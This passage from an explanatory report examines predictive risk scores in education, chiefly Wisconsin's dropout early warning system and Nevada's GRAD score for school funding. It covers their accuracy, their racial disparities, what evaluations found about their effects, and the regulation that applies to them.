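Small samples can make corrections look better or worse than they are. Lin and Stinar had at most 714 students in any dataset, and their results varied widely in both directions. At Berkeley, where the data covered 1.97 million enrollments, the best correction narrowed the gaps by at most 1.5 points. The dropout result from Sha and colleagues is an exception. It showed a large improvement on a large dataset with little loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether chance could explain it.

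The Open University data allow the closest comparison, because both Sha and colleagues and Dang and colleagues used them to study men and women. Sha and colleagues reduced ABROCA from 0.041 to 0.018 by balancing the data for a model of who passes a course. Dang and colleagues' reweighting left it at about 0.018 in most of the models that predicted individual marks. The teams used different models, outcomes and corrections, any of which could explain the different results. However, even a fair model would typically have an ABROCA of around 0.013 when tested on about 5,000 students, as Sha and colleagues' model was, so little measurable gap remained after their correction.

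## What happens when schools act on the predictions

Correcting a model changes which students it flags, but a flag helps a student only if the school responds usefully. Few studies have followed students long enough to find out whether flagging them helps. The most informative cases are Wisconsin, which scored its middle school students for about a decade, and Nevada, where a company's score determines which students their schools receive extra money for.

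### Wisconsin's high-risk label

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 inputs, including race, gender, family income and test scores, to estimate each student's chance of finishing high school on time. Counselors mostly used the risk label that came with the estimate. The system labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk.

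In April 2023, Todd Feathers reported on DEWS for The Markup in "False Alarm". *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), The Markup's follow-up with students' reactions, summarizes the finding that the algorithms didn't work and might be harming educators' perceptions of students of color. The department replied, according to PBS Wisconsin, that DEWS uses the past to predict the future so that schools can change course in the present.

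Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) judged the predictions more favorably in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They compared the risk labels of about 215,000 eighth graders with whether the students later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk ones.

The labels sorted students well, since students labeled high risk failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as those labeled low risk. But more than two-thirds of the high-risk students did graduate on time, so a teacher who took the label to mean that a student would not graduate on time would usually be wrong.

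White and non-White students with the same chance of graduating also got different scores. Among students with an 80% chance, White students had a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. Both scores are far too low, but a counselor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, even though their risk was the same. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole range of scores, and a similar one for students with disabilities and students from poorer families. This can happen even when a model also gives disadvantaged students more false alarms, as in Virginia's course model, which Bird and colleagues studied.

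### Whether the label helped

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of the label with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The department added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's score and labeled the student high risk if the result was below 0.785. Students with results of 0.784 and 0.786 are almost identical, but only the first gets the label. If students just below the cutoff graduate more often than students just above it, the label is the likely reason.

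Let $u$ be the score with the margin added, $t$ the cutoff, and $D$ equal to 1 for students below the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The researchers fitted a line on each side:

$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \gamma(u-t) + \beta(u-t)D + \text{error}$$

$Y$ is 1 if the student graduated on time. The terms with $(u-t)$ allow graduation to rise or fall smoothly with the score, and $\tau$ is the jump at the cutoff.

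Using 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, the researchers estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). For a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one, the estimated gain was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Separate analyses of non-White students and of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch showed no clear sign of a different effect.

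A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But with an interval this wide, the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore equally weak evidence that the label helped and that it did nothing.

It also provides little evidence about the harm that The Markup feared. If the label led some teachers to expect less of a student and others to arrange tutoring, $\tau$ would measure only the net effect. The comparison also doesn't cover students far below the cutoff, who would have been labeled high risk under almost any rule.

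Little is known about what schools did with the labels. About two-thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year, and the study of the label's effect included only those districts. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk students but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. If the label had no effect, the records can't show whether the help failed or students never received any.

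### Trials in other schools

Randomized trials have tested whole warning systems, which usually include staff training and meetings as well as flags. Perdomo and colleagues describe the largest trial, by Faria and colleagues (2017), which covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. About half the schools were randomly assigned to adopt a system. After a year, slightly fewer students at these schools were chronically absent, but the numbers with suspensions or low grade averages had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same trial more favorably, saying that the system also reduced course failure. A second trial, by Mac Iver and colleagues (2019), followed 41 schools for two years and had similar results.

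One year is too short to see an effect on graduation. The schools in the first trial also had serious trouble putting the system into practice, so its small benefits may reflect the difficulty of organizing help more than the value of flags.

Average effects can also hide differences between groups. Education Week (2024) reported on a study by Yusuf Canbolat of a warning system in a large urban district. The system identified students who were missing more than 10% of classes, but attendance improved only among those from high-income families. An audit of the flags could have missed this inequality because it arose after students were flagged. Wealthier families may have found it easier to respond when the school contacted them, for example because they had a car or more flexible working hours, but this is a guess. If it is right, a district that wanted equal results would have to offer poorer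 families more help after the same flag.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One used everything, including each student's test scores, attendance and race. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending, average mathematics scores and local income. The table compares the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk:

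| | Individual and school information | School and district information only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The researchers argue that the second list is just as useful. Suppose some form of help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless it is already close to 100%. Each list has about 4,400 students, so helping everyone on either list would produce about 220 more graduates.

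This depends on the help working equally well for everyone on both lists. The first list contains about 1,700 students who would not graduate on time, and the second about 1,400. If the help instead got one in eight of those students to graduate on time, it would add about 215 on-time graduates from the first list and 175 from the second. The individual scores would then be useful, though perhaps not enough to justify their cost. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the help could also benefit the second list more, because its students are closer to graduating and might respond better.

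School information predicts graduation so well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. More than two-thirds of the students in those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Within a given school environment, race, gender and test scores are fairly weak predictors of graduation. The researchers warn against assuming the same of places with a very different makeup, such as New York City.

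This limits what fairness between individuals can achieve. In 2019–20, 94% of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. If most of that gap lies between schools, a model could treat every pair of classmates fairly and barely change the gap. Better calibration would move some non-White students up the list, but it wouldn't give their schools more counselors or smaller classes. One of the students who wrote for The Markup similarly argued that the state should use the predictions to improve places like the north side of Milwaukee instead of labeling children. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further, arguing that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice no matter how accurate it is.

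Choosing by school is unfair in its own way, because students who share a school environment get the same score and a struggling student in a successful school is overlooked. For 10% of students in the test data, the individual model predicted less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school model did not rate them as high risk. Perdomo and colleagues argue that these students' schools have fewer struggling students and more staff time for each of them. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

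### Nevada's score for school funding

Nevada used to give schools extra money for every student eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, then became the first state to base this funding on machine learning. State law, as quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, now defines at-risk students as the 20% of students who most need help to graduate. The state identifies them using the GRAD score from Infinite Campus, the company whose warning system Christie and colleagues audited.

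The score runs from 50 to 150, and a lower score means higher risk. The Nevada Independent gives the cutoff as 72. Education Week (2024), in a separate article on Nevada, reported that a student's score can change daily.

The Nevada Department of Education has published the numbers before and after the change:

| School year | Measure | Students funded as at risk | Total funding | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
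| 2022–23 | Free or reduced-price lunch | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | GRAD score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | GRAD score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* gives a higher starting figure of 288,000. In 2023–24 the score flagged 97,395 students, but Nevada provided no extra money for about 34,000 of them because they already brought in funding as English learners or special education students.

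Total funding almost tripled while the number of funded students fell by more than three-quarters, so most counties gained. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, went from $51.8 million to $165.3 million. Three of the 17 counties, Elko, Churchill and Humboldt, received less in the first year. Elko's funding fell from $1.6 million to just over $1.1 million. All three had been getting more per student than most counties under the old rule, which explains part of the drop.

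Some charter schools lost much more. At Coral Academy of Science in Las Vegas, 1,021 students counted under the old rule and 29 under the new one, and the school's funding fell from $246,145 to $91,004. A year later, only five students counted and the school received $16,474. Its students may be doing well despite being poor, in which case the score worked as the law required. But the school still has to teach about a thousand low-income students with less extra money than before.

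In *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report for the state, Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) found that the score flagged 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students. Measured by statistical parity, this gap is very large. In Nevada it means that Black students are about five times as likely as White students to bring their school an extra $3,000, whereas a similar gap in Navigate meant that more Black students received a discouraging label.

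Of the flagged students, 96% were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 82% of all students in the state. These figures imply that the score did not flag about 77% of eligible students. It also did not flag 46% of children in foster care. Tanner and colleagues consider the score better targeted than a category such as poverty, because not every poor student is likely to drop out. New America objects that the state has moved away from supporting students in poverty without gaining transparency or better targeting.

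The dispute depends on how accurate the score is. Tanner and colleagues assume that it correctly identifies the risk of not graduating. They show that it agrees with test results, with 60% of flagged students at the lowest level in English compared with 26% of the others, but a low test score isn't the same as failing to graduate. The audit by Christie and colleagues doesn't show how many at-risk students in each group the score misses under a single cutoff, which Nevada uses. To judge whether the funding is fair, the state would need to know what share of the students in each group who didn't graduate had scored above 72.

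Outsiders can't work this out from the formula because, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported, the company keeps the weight of each input private. The inputs include how often a parent logs into the school's website, how many parents live at home and which language the family speaks. In the first year they also included gender, race and country of birth, although Baker and colleagues had described Infinite Campus as leaving demographics out. The secrecy has drawn criticism within the legislature (Great Basin Sun, *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*). The public body that uses the model doesn't control it, which was also the case at the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied.

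### An unstable list

The list of funded students changes quickly. Between the first two counts that used the score, 47% of the students on the list dropped off. Some had left the state's schools or qualified for other funding, but 16,984 students, or 27% of the original list, dropped off because their scores changed. Another 19,055 joined for the same reason. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 36% of its at-risk students in a year. Tanner and colleagues calculate that it would have lost only 7% if the state had counted students whose families receive certain public benefits.

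Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns on school funding, argues in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that the system punishes success, because students who improve with the extra help stop qualifying for it. Some of the 16,984 students may have improved in this way. Others may have been near the cutoff and moved a few points by chance. Because the law funds a fixed fifth of students, a student can also lose their place without improving if another student becomes more at risk than they are.

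Nevada also directs help to whole schools, which gives some evidence on the approach Perdomo and colleagues prefer. The state gives extra support to one-star schools, the lowest rating. Those schools enroll 39% of the state's at-risk students, and a third of their students are at risk. Tanner and colleagues found that the support generally improved mathematics and English results, particularly in Clark County, but at-risk students gained somewhat less than their classmates. Supporting a low-rated school therefore seems to help its at-risk students, but it may not help them catch up with their classmates, and most of the state's at-risk students attend other schools.

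Nevada has been reconsidering its definition of "at-risk" for most of the time it has used it. In March 2024 the Nevada Commission on School Funding voted to remove the one-fifth limit from the law and let the State Board of Education set the number of students every two years. More than two years later, the commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed this as a possible topic for a bill. In August 2025 a subcommittee heard preliminary work on other ways to identify at-risk students (Nevada Department of Education, 2025). By October it was considering public benefits, homelessness, foster care and low test performance, but the commission heard that these measures identified fewer students than the score did.

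As of April 2026, the group working on the definition was still waiting for data on the effect of the at-risk funding, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes several educational uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is admitted, evaluating what students have learned, and assessing what level of education a student should receive. Evaluation counts even when it is meant to steer a student's learning, so the rule could cover tutoring software that decides whether a student has mastered a skill. The Act doesn't list dropout prediction separately, and whether a warning system is covered may depend on what the school uses it to decide. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight, but an amendment in July 2026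 postponed these duties to December 2027.

In the United States, the debate has been about civil rights laws passed decades ago. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, describes a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that used Wisconsin's dropout risk system as an example. The group argued that these laws should already protect students from racial discrimination by such systems but were not doing so. Applying the laws to a model would mean choosing between conflicting measures of fairness.

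State law can also determine how a school system uses predictions. In Nevada, the legislature would have to remove the one-fifth limit, but the law lets the State Board choose the measure, so the board could replace the company's score without a new statute.
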